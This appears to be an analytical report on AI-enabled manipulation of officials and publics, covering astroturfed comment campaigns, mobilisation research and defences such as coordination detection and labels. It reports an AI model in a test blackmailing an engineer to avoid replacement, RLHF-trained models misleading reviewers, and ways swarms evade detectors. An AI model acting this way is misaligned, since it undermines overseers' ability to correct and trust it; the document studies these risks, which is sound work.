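The case people most often cite as proof that AI can sway officials is also one of the most uncertain. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency rejected rules that would have charged fees on gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments.

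The emails came through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. After the Los Angeles Times published *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026), CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI had not written the emails, but environmental campaigners doubt this. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency found the emails suspicious but did not conclude that AI had generated them.

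It is also unclear how many of the supposed senders had agreed to take part. The agency contacted 172 of them, and only five replied. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of disowned emails could be from about 15% to 95%. Clevinger suggested that people might have forgotten after nearly a year. Forgetting would not explain an email that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing one of the rules his staff had written.

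Nobody has disclosed who paid for the emails. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. That connection gives investigators a reason to look into the funding, but it doesn't show that the gas company paid.

Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", though he had an interest in saying so. The board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge and that many people at the meeting worried about the cost. The board rejected the rules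 7–5, so the emails decided the outcome only if at least two of the seven opponents would otherwise have voted for the rules.

| Consultation | Suspect comments | Written by AI? | Who paid? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Nearly 18 million of 22 million | No | Broadband companies, for about 8.5 million | Repeal went ahead as proposed |
| UK vapes, 2023 | 90,835 of 118,756 | No, multiple choice only | Unknown | Ban went ahead |
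| Southern California heaters, 2025 | Unknown share of more than 20,000 | Firm denies it | Undisclosed | Board rejected the rules; cause disputed |
| EU tobacco, 2026 | 22,500 of about 65,000 analysed | Yes | Philip Morris, for the main tool | Proposal expected around the end of 2026 |

Two smaller campaigns came to light because officials or journalists contacted the supposed senders. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that their constituents had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents denied sending emails that opposed clean-air rules. Those emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, according to *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary by advocates of the rules.

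### From air quality to AI

Someone could use the same methods in a consultation on an AI law, though none of these decisions was about AI. Officials would have trouble recognising fake comments by their style. In the group-chat experiment by Yan and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were not significantly better at telling AI teammates from human ones. The British bots were easy to find only because they all filled in the form in the same unusual way.

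Officials can also respond by giving less weight to all comments, which would reduce the influence of real majorities as well as artificial ones. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told *Planning Magazine* that the effort it took to comment used to help officials see what mattered to people, and that AI could eliminate that effort.

A developer considering withdrawing a model has better information than a regulator. It can see which complaints come from paying customers, how often they use the model and whether they really cancel. So a developer should be harder to influence with fake accounts than a regulator. Real users attached to the model would be harder to dismiss, especially if their complaints were reasonable.

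### Reviewers who rely on what AI writes

The direct route depends on how overseers respond to AI. They differ from the people in most persuasion experiments because they know more about the subject, may expect manipulation and can check what a system tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew relatively much about the issue (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0). But the participants were members of the public discussing British policy, so the result may not apply to a specialist judging whether a model is safe.

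Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. AI may therefore also change the mind of an auditor who starts out sceptical. But auditors can take days over a decision and consult colleagues, while these participants answered right after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

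*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on a task closer to an overseer's job, checking an AI's answers. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Reviewers had three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. The training made the model better at convincing reviewers but no better at the tasks. Reviewers accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

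The training rewarded answers that looked right to people, including some that were wrong, though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The reviewers might have done better with more time, and newer training methods rely more on automatic checks. But overseers also work to deadlines, and many of their questions, such as whether a model is safe to release, can't be checked automatically.

People may also trust agreeable systems more than they should. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, people rated their trust in supportive AI teammates at 5.57 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.87 for teammates the researchers had told to disagree. An evaluator who works with an agreeable assistant every day might check its reports less carefully.

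Officials already make mistakes by relying on AI. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four criminal cases. False material reached the courts even though prosecutors are trained to check evidence and their mistakes can deprive people of their freedom. These errors don't suggest that the AI system was trying to get anyone convicted.

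Developers have also tested how models treat people who plan to replace them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model and its safety tests, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. When the scenario gave it more options, it tended to plead with decision-makers instead.

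This comes closer than flattery to an attempt to steer overseers, because the model chose actions that could change a decision about itself. But the researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few choices, and had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The test shows that a model could behave this way under those conditions, but not that it had a lasting aim outside the scenario or that a real engineer would have given in.

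### Telling pleasing from steering

A model that wants nothing except approval should tell reviewers what they hope to hear. A model that is trying to steer them should push towards the same outcome even when they hope for something else. Researchers could therefore ask a model to write safety reports from the same test results, varying what the reviewer hopes to find and whether the report is about the model itself or another one. Suppose it recommended release this often:

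| Subject of the report | Reviewer hopes to release it | Reviewer hopes to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 75% | 25% |
| The model itself | 85% | 65% |

In these invented figures, the reviewer's hopes change the recommendation rate by an average of 35 percentage points (80% against 45%), a sign that the model tries to please the reviewer. The model also recommends its own release 75% of the time, compared with 50% for another model's. The 65% figure is the most revealing because it covers cases where the model favours itself at the risk of annoying the reviewer.

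Even that would not prove that the model was trying to steer anyone, since its training text might have contained a lot of praise for the company's products. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model in some tests that the decision is already final. Habitual praise should continue, but an attempt to influence the decision would have no purpose. They could also have the reviewer reject the first report. A model trying to steer the reviewer would be more likely to try new arguments or approach someone else, while one trying to please the reviewer would tend to agree with the rejection.

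The test instructions should leave out any mention of the model's goals, and the scenarios should resemble ordinary work. Otherwise, the model may just be acting out a familiar story about a rebellious machine. Its written reasoning could help show why it acted, but a stated motive is weak evidence on its own because models also write what they have learned people expect.

Such tests are easy to run on a model. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 reports in each condition, which software can produce in a day. Finding out whether the reports would change a real overseer's decision is much harder. An experiment with 50 professional evaluators in each group, each making one decision, could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. Companies could learn more from the same people by asking each of them to judge many reports with known faults, some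 written by AI and some by colleagues, and counting the faults they miss.

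## How AI differs from social media, broadcasting and canvassing

Campaigners used radio, doorstep canvassing and social media to get people to vote, march and riot long before chatbots existed. The best field studies of these channels suggest that people often act because someone they know is acting, an influence that a chatbot can't easily imitate. AI can adapt to each person as a canvasser does, and AI agents in a public forum could surround people with apparent supporters of a cause. Human organisers have long done both, so AI's main advantage is that it is cheaper, although this matters because some tactics are practical only when they cost almost nothing.

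### Five channels compared

| | Broadcasting | Canvassing | Social media feed | Private chatbot | AI agents in public spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks to whom | One to many | One to one | Many to many | One system to each user separately | One operator, posing as many people, to a group |
| Main cost | Airtime | Wages or volunteers' time | Winning attention | Finding people who will talk | Keeping accounts believable |
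| Does the message adapt? | No | Yes | Little, though the platform chooses who sees it | Yes | Yes |
| Do people see others responding? | No, but they know others are listening | Only if the canvasser tells them | Yes | No | Yes, but some of the others are fake |
| Do existing ties carry it? | Only afterwards, in conversation | Within households, or if neighbours canvass | Yes | No | Only if real members pass it on |
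| Who controls it? | The station's owner or the state | The campaign | The platform | The developer | The operator, until the platform steps in |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the move from broadcasting to social media as a change from one-to-many to many-to-many communication, but social media also carries one-to-many communication. During the August 2024 riots in Britain, the far-right activist Tommy Robinson commented on events through a Telegram channel, where one person posts to many followers. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Influencers Indirectly Mobilize Action and Legitimate Violence* describes an analysis of 230 of the channel's messages and videos, which consistently presented the protesters as "the people". The analysis shows how one speaker can tell followers who belongs to their group without openly calling for violence, but it does not show how many people rioted as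 a result.

The cost of a conversation depends mostly on whether the persuader has to find an audience. A canvasser who earns $20 an hour and holds five conversations an hour costs $4 per conversation. The chatbot conversations that Chen and colleagues bought through Meta cost nearly as much, at $2.64 to $3.68 each, and almost all of that was spent on getting people to talk. AI is therefore much cheaper than a canvasser only where it already has an audience, as a popular chatbot does.

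### Broadcasts and doorsteps

Unlike a chatbot, a broadcast can't answer questions, but its listeners know that other people are hearing the same thing. Eric Arias tested how much this matters in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019), using a radio soap opera about violence against women in a small Mexican community. Hearing it privately had no detectable effect on people's views. Residents who could tell that their neighbours were hearing it too became more likely to reject such violence, though also more pessimistic about whether it would decline. The programme was the same, so the difference probably came from knowing that others were listening. If this holds beyond one community, a chatbot that talks to people privately could make a good case against a social norm without changing it.

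Broadcasts can also affect people who never hear them. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a popular radio station urged violence against the Tutsi minority. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with better and worse reception in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) and attributed about 10% of the violence, or 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The estimate assumes that villages with good reception did not differ in other ways that affected the violence.

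Canvassers reach far fewer people but can have a large effect on each. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000), by Alan Gerber and Donald Green, reports an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Canvassers raised turnout by roughly 9 percentage points among the people they spoke to. Letters had a slight effect and phone calls had none. But canvassers reached less than a third of the people on their list, so the effect across the whole list was under 3 points.

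A doorstep conversation can also influence someone else in the home. In *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), David Nickerson sent canvassers to households with two voters. The canvassers spoke to whoever opened the door about either voting or recycling. About 60% of the effect on that person's turnout passed to the other voter. The experiment in which AI outperformed professional canvassers at raising donations did not measure whether donors influenced the people they lived with.

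### Friends' faces on Facebook

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested whether ties between friends also matter online. It covered US adults who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message urging them to vote, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

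The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. Without the faces, the estimated effect was zero, though the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.55 points. The difference between the two messages was statistically significant.

Both messages included the count, and about 12 million people pressed the button that day. Showing a large number of strangers did not measurably raise turnout, but adding a few familiar faces did. This is a reason to doubt that an artificial majority can mobilise people by its size alone, and fake accounts might first have to become people's friends.

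Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, whom they identified by how often people interacted on the site. Users had about ten close friends on average. The other 93% of their Facebook friends had no detectable effect on whether they voted. The researchers suspect that some of the influence happened face to face.

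Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Turnout rose by 0.24 percentage points, which they estimate meant 90,000 extra voters directly and 180,000 through close friends. The direct effect was statistically significant only once they accounted for who had voted in 2010. They also tested ordinary news feed stories about friends who had voted. These had no significant effect on their own, and there was no sign of an effect spreading to close friends. People may easily miss such stories among everything else in a feed.

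Suppose an AI conversation raises turnout by 2 points, five times as much as Facebook's message did in 2010. A campaign would need 17 million conversations to bring out 340,000 voters directly. At $2.64 each, they would cost about $45 million. If each new voter influenced close friends as much as in 2010, the campaign would need only 3 million conversations, at a cost of $8 million. But Facebook's message included a button for telling friends, while a chatbot conversation is private, so its effect may not spread in the same way.

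### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Unlike voting, protesting requires people to turn up at the same place and time. Cities with more social media users may have more protests, but perhaps only because the same sort of people do both. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) tested whether social media itself has an effect by using chance differences in how VK, which became Russia's most popular social network, spread between cities. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 and first invited students from his own university in St Petersburg, whose friends and relatives back home then joined. Cities that happened to have sent more students there in Durov's years therefore had more VK users five years after the launch. Sending more students several years earlier or later made no such difference.

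In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in the parliamentary elections. Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10% more users of the social network VK in a city made a protest there 4.6 percentage points more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%.

They later found that they had the wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities. *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) explains that correcting these alone made their method too weak to give a useful answer. The analysis adjusts for each city's distance from Moscow and from St Petersburg, and the corrected distances were so similar that the method could hardly distinguish between them. Using driving distances instead gave estimates of about 4.3 points and 18%. Several other remedies gave similar results, but the uncertainty is large. With driving distances, the effect on the chance of a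 protest could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.6 points.

VK seems to have increased protest by helping people find each other, rather than by turning them against the government. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users. The network's effect on protest was greater in larger cities, where it is harder to organise by word of mouth. Among larger cities, those where users were split between VK and Facebook had less protest, although people discussed the fraud on both.

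If so, a private chatbot lacks the feature that mattered most, because ten thousand people could each ask one about the same protest without knowing about the others.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In Granovetter's model, people join once they see enough others joining. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found the reverse among 1,234 university students in Hong Kong. A week before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, they asked the students whether they planned to go and to guess how many other participants did. The true figure was 17%, counting those who thought they probably would. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure.

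Fewer of the students who had guessed too low went now that they expected a bigger turnout, while more of those who had guessed too high went now that they expected a smaller one. Some may have felt that a big march didn't need them, and others may have wanted to show their commitment, which going to a small march does better. The students also thought that a bigger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown.

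The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because only about 3% of the students, fewer than 40 people, reported going. Cantoni and colleagues expect this pattern mainly in long-running movements in partly free places. They think a larger expected turnout may well encourage people to join a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail.

Both patterns can occur in the same person. Suppose someone thinks a march needs 10,000 people to have any effect. If they expect 2,000, going seems pointless. If they expect 9,500, it seems important, and if they expect 50,000, they may feel free to stay at home. An operator who fakes a huge crowd could therefore reduce actual turnout. The Hong Kong students also learned only a percentage, whereas Facebook users saw their friends, so a general turnout figure may affect people differently from news about people they know.

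### Strangers in the feed

In 2016, Russia tried to influence Americans through Twitter accounts that posed as fellow citizens. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the campaign and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. In this sample, 1% of users, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

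Users also had far more posts from other sources in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, they had an average of 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Even with ten times as many Russian posts, their feeds would still have had more from the news media.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or votes. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a likely range from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase. They also found no sign that the operation mobilised Trump's existing supporters, using a measure that included people who stayed at home.

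The study is observational and covers only Twitter. Because so few people were heavily exposed, it provides little evidence about what would happen if heavy exposure were more widespread. AI could make that possible by running more accounts and adapting them to more communities. But most users who saw the Russian posts did so because ordinary accounts they followed had shared them, so the operation already had some help from existing ties. Following someone on Twitter is a weak tie, though, and on Facebook only close friends affected voting.

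### Movements that grow fast and tire early

The political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg explained in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012) how online protests can grow without the organisations that Olson thought large groups needed. People adapt a broad slogan, such as "We are the 99 percent", to their own lives and share it with friends, without having to join anything or agree on a programme first. They find this rewarding in itself, so they may do it even if others free ride.

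The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that this speed can leave a movement fragile. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses for over a year from December 1955, and had to organise car pools to get people to work. Running a boycott like this teaches people to make decisions together and settle disputes. A movement that fills a square within a week has had little practice at either, so it may struggle to change tactics or negotiate once the government responds.

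AI could add to this problem. If an assistant writes their leaflets and plans their meetings, the tenants can start a campaign sooner, but they may never learn how to deal with a disagreement. But movements often lose momentum because a few volunteers do all the dull work, and AI could take over some of it.

Organisers have noticed that online attention does not always lead to action. In *It's time for movements to rethink social media* (Khalili, 2026), a campaigner describes making a video to promote a petition about a United Nations appointment. At least a million people watched it, but the petition, which had 49,000 signatures two months earlier, barely grew. The response was probably around one signature per thousand viewers or lower, since even that rate would have added only about 2%. Khalili acknowledges that the video may have been unconvincing or the link hard to find, but concludes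 that movements can meet people on social media and must do the real organising elsewhere.

A chatbot that talked to interested viewers might get more of them to sign, as in the petition experiments. But Khalili's viewers would first have to agree to talk to it, and afterwards they still wouldn't know one another.

### What protesters have used AI for

Protest movements already use chatbots, though mostly for research and publicity. In June 2024, Kenyans protested against a finance bill that would have raised taxes. A software developer made Finance Bill GPT, a custom version of ChatGPT that answered questions about the bill. Another tool covered corruption scandals involving politicians. These tools may have made people angrier or better informed, but protesters used social media to spread the word and agree on where to meet. Nobody seems to have measured whether the chatbots led anyone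 to march.

In Nepal, young people protested in September 2025 after the government blocked 26 social media platforms. The BBC reported that one group of activists had used ChatGPT and other AI tools to make roughly 50 short videos about corruption and the lifestyles of politicians' children. They posted them on TikTok, which the government had not blocked. AI helped make the videos, but a social network delivered them and showed viewers how others reacted.

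After Nepal's prime minister resigned, protesters used Discord, a group-chat platform, to debate who should lead an interim government and hold a poll. Later that month, young Moroccans used a Discord server to organise protests over health care and education. In both countries, Discord let participants see one another's messages, which a private chatbot does not allow.

Nepal's ban on social media isn't a good test of whether people can organise without it, because TikTok stayed open and people were protesting partly against the ban itself.

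### New in kind, or only cheaper?

If AI agents took part in a group's discussions and also talked to its members individually, they could persuade people to act by responding to each person's doubts, which a public feed can't do. They could also show each person what others in the group are doing, which a private chat doesn't.

Good human organisers already work like this. A union organiser listens to each worker's worries in private, then reads out the number of signed cards at a meeting. Collecting conditional promises doesn't require AI either. The 500 tenants could use a simple web form where each agrees to withhold the rent only if 300 others do, and which displays the result once enough have signed.

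The difference in cost is very large, however. Talking to each of the 500 tenants for half an hour a week would take 250 hours, the work of about seven full-time organisers. If each AI conversation costs 5 cents in computing, 500 of them would cost $25. Few tenants' associations could pay seven organisers, but almost any could find $25, so AI would let them do for the first time what a rich union has done for decades.

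AI also makes deception easier. A government can pay hundreds of people to pose as citizens, but it has to recruit and supervise them, and any of them might talk to a journalist. With an AI system, far fewer people need to know about the deception.

A single AI system could talk privately with every member of a large group and also be their source for what the others intend to do, a combination with few close precedents. In a tenants' campaign, it could tell nervous tenants that 400 neighbours have already pledged, and tell those tempted to free ride that the campaign is just short of its target. A team of canvassers could try the same thing, but they would have to coordinate hundreds of different stories and keep them consistent for weeks. There is no good evidence that anyone has used AI in this way. Neighbours who compared what they had been told would soon notice, so the risk is greater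 in groups whose members rarely meet.

It is less clear that AI agents could replace the close friends whose influence mattered in the Facebook experiments. An agent that spends months in a forum may come to seem like a friend, and doing this in thousands of forums at once would be too expensive with human operators. But the close friends in the experiments probably knew each other in person. Nobody has tested whether an AI agent posing as an online friend could get people to vote or march.

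### Would social media have reached them anyway?

Someone who marches after talking to a chatbot might also have marched after seeing a friend's post. To separate the effects of the two, a movement could randomly divide its supporters into four groups before a march. One group would see which of their friends were going, one would talk to an AI system about going, one would do both, and one would do neither. The table gives invented attendance figures for three of the groups.

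| | No AI conversation | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see friends' plans | 2% | 4% |
| Sees friends' plans | 5% | To be measured |

If attendance in the last group were also about 5%, the AI would be adding nobody beyond those whom friends already bring out. If it were about 7%, the AI would be bringing out additional people. If it were 10%, the two would be working better together than separately, perhaps because friends make the march seem worthwhile and the AI helps with practical obstacles such as childcare.

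To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 7%, the movement would need about 2,200 people in each group. In practice, it would need more, because supporters talk to each other. It should also count people as they arrive, since the Hong Kong study had to rely on what students reported afterwards.

Researchers could also look for another accident like the one that spread VK. If a phone company included a chatbot in its contracts in some regions but not in similar ones, researchers could compare how many people later protested in each. Conversations that users agreed to share would help explain any difference. For example, AI may well have mobilised someone who first heard of a march from a chatbot and whose friends were all staying at home, but probably not someone who had already arranged to go with friends and asked only about bus times.

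## Which protections would work

No protection now in use would reliably stop a small, careful set of fake accounts. The most promising measures are checking who is taking part and telling people what an AI system has been instructed to do. Merely labeling a message as AI-generated barely changes its effect. Developers' safety thresholds and the EU's ban on manipulation target much larger harms.

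All of these protections can be tested against one case. Suppose a residents' group with 30 active members is discussing a council plan to close a street to through traffic. Ten more accounts join, posing as neighbours. AI runs all ten, and nobody discloses this. The accounts chat about bins and lost cats, and once a day each one urges the group to oppose the plan. They make up a quarter of the group, about the share at which committed minorities started to win over the majority in the naming experiments.

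### Looking for coordination instead of judging content

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, with public audits of the monitoring. Platforms would have to judge only whether the accounts are acting separately, not whether their claims are true. Schroeder and colleagues expect some manipulation to escape detection, but hope monitoring will make it costlier and riskier. They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

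Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well such detection works. They took real posts from up to 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram and added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, so they knew which channels were fake. A language model wrote the fake channels' posts, with ten ordinary ones a day as cover and either one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

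Operators could easily defeat the older detection methods. A detector for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but did no better than chance once each channel reworded the message. One that looked for simultaneous posting failed when the channels spread their posts over six hours. A newer method compares the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, and it worked almost perfectly when a campaign's channels pushed their message four times a day. When they pushed it once a day and in vague terms, at most about one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

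False alarms are a bigger problem, because genuine channels far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a platform has 100,000 channels, campaigns run 100 of them, and the detector is strict enough to catch 80 of those. Against the loud campaigns, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels, which would be about 300 here. Against the hardest quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, which would be more than 16,500. If the platform removed every flagged channel, it would silence nearly four genuine channels for each fake one with the loud campaigns, and about 200 with the quiet one.

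The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the quiet case, the detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a cruder detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, though that was only five of eight. Channels that relay the same news agencies can look coordinated even if they have never been in contact.

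Even before chatbots, detectors did worse on campaigns they hadn't seen. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a program to tell state-backed Twitter campaigns from legitimate communities, such as academics and members of the US Congress. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, its score fell from 0.98 on campaigns it had already seen to 0.71 on new ones, mainly because it raised more false alarms.

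Real movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell them apart from swarms. Operators could also train a swarm to copy the pattern of a genuine movement. Hidden identities don't prove that a movement is fake either. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the research, gives the example of Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities to avoid reprisals.

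Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this in a simulated Telegram where AI ran every channel, and all the detectors failed. Posts from the innocent channels were so alike that the typical channel scored about 40 times higher for coordination than a real channel. Posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI. Detectors may also flag a campaign's victims. In each of two runs of the simulation, 15 innocent channels repeated the campaign's message, and the detector flagged 11 of them, compared with about half of the other innocent channels.

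Platforms could instead leave the decision to users. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that mark posts likely to come from a swarm and let each user hide them. But a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents' posts hidden.

### One person, one account

Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a real person with only one account. In its least intrusive form, a trusted body checks the person once and issues a cryptographic credential. The platform can then confirm that the credential is valid without learning whose it is. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger checks of this kind among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They suggest repeating the check periodically, since people can hijack verified accounts, and perhaps charging a small fee.

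Proof of personhood protects a country better than it protects a single street. If people would rent out their credentials for £20 each, ten fake neighbours would cost £200, which a company with an interest in the street could easily afford. Placing ten fakes in each of 5,000 groups across a country would cost £1 million.

Verifying that a person holds each account can also harm honest users. Millions of people online have no official identification, and checks based on faces or fingerprints create privacy risks. Rules that require real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Verification also doesn't show that the account holder wrote the message. The Philip Morris customers who submitted AI-written comments to the European Commission would have passed such a check.

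A residents' group could run its own check by mailing a code to each address and recording only that someone there had used it. Outsiders would find this much harder to get around than an online form. But it could exclude people without a fixed address, and a tenant who fears the landlord might prefer not to register.

### Whether the voices are independent

Lee and Lee propose showing users whether AI agents that agree with one another share tools, memory or sources. This suits products in which one company runs all the agents and knows what each has read. They also suggest making users pause when opinions converge quickly, though this takes effort and may not be worth it for minor decisions. Both proposals still need testing.

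In a public forum, the platform would have to estimate how independent the accounts are. By the earlier formula for averages, n voices whose errors have a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.9 for the ten AI accounts, they are worth 1.1 independent voices. Ten real neighbours who have all read the same leaflet might have a ρ of 0.5, which makes them worth 1.8.

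An accurate independence label would therefore discount the real neighbours almost as much as the fake accounts. That is fair if the group wants to know whether the closure will lengthen journeys, because ten people repeating one leaflet add little evidence. But it is wrong if the group wants to know how many residents object, because the ten neighbours still count as ten residents, unlike the AI accounts.

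### What a label changes

Many lawmakers favour labelling what AI writes. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages, but some participants read that the author was an AI model, some read that it was a human expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a likely range from −1.7 to 2.0. Few people had firm views on these policies, which made it easier for the messages to persuade them.

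A label might matter more in conversation, where people may not expect a machine to argue with them. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy in July 2026. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim.

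| What people saw | Shift in attitude (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

In every group, 98 to 99% of people realised they were talking to AI, so the plain label added almost no information. Seeing the instructions halved the persuasive effect and made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable. An honest campaign that disclosed its instructions would also lose influence and approval. Users may get used to these notices, and a dishonest operator can write a false one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures that are binding and open to audit.

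Warning people about the danger without revealing the AI's instructions may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

Labels at least seem to do little harm to useful AI tools. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to group discussions. Labelling the bot as AI did not significantly change how many different arguments participants raised.

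These experiments tested how convincing an argument is, but the ten accounts also influence residents by making the opposition look larger. Labelling each account would tell residents that ten of the objectors are not neighbours, which could matter a great deal even if the arguments remained just as convincing. Nobody seems to have tested this. The obvious objection is that an operator who wants to fake a majority won't label the accounts.

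### What developers watch for

A developer can test how manipulative a model is before releasing it and ban customers who misuse it afterwards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely. Google must then add safeguards, such as monitoring or checks on users, and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company.

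Google calls the threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment that measures both behaviour and attitudes, comparing people steered by a model, whether or not it was explicitly instructed to steer them, with people who have no AI conversation. But a test of one person with one model could miss the risk from a model that can pose as ten neighbours, even if it is no more persuasive than one.

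When Google judges the remaining risk, it may also consider whether other companies' public models are as capable and less protected. That makes sense for one company, since holding back its model would add little safety. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify releasing its own. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

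OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and now tracks three other areas. The original framework, a trial version from 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes part of the company's explanation, that it already bans using its products to manipulate political views. Mowshowitz objected that covering persuasion had been one of the framework's strengths and that other companies' versions left it out. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

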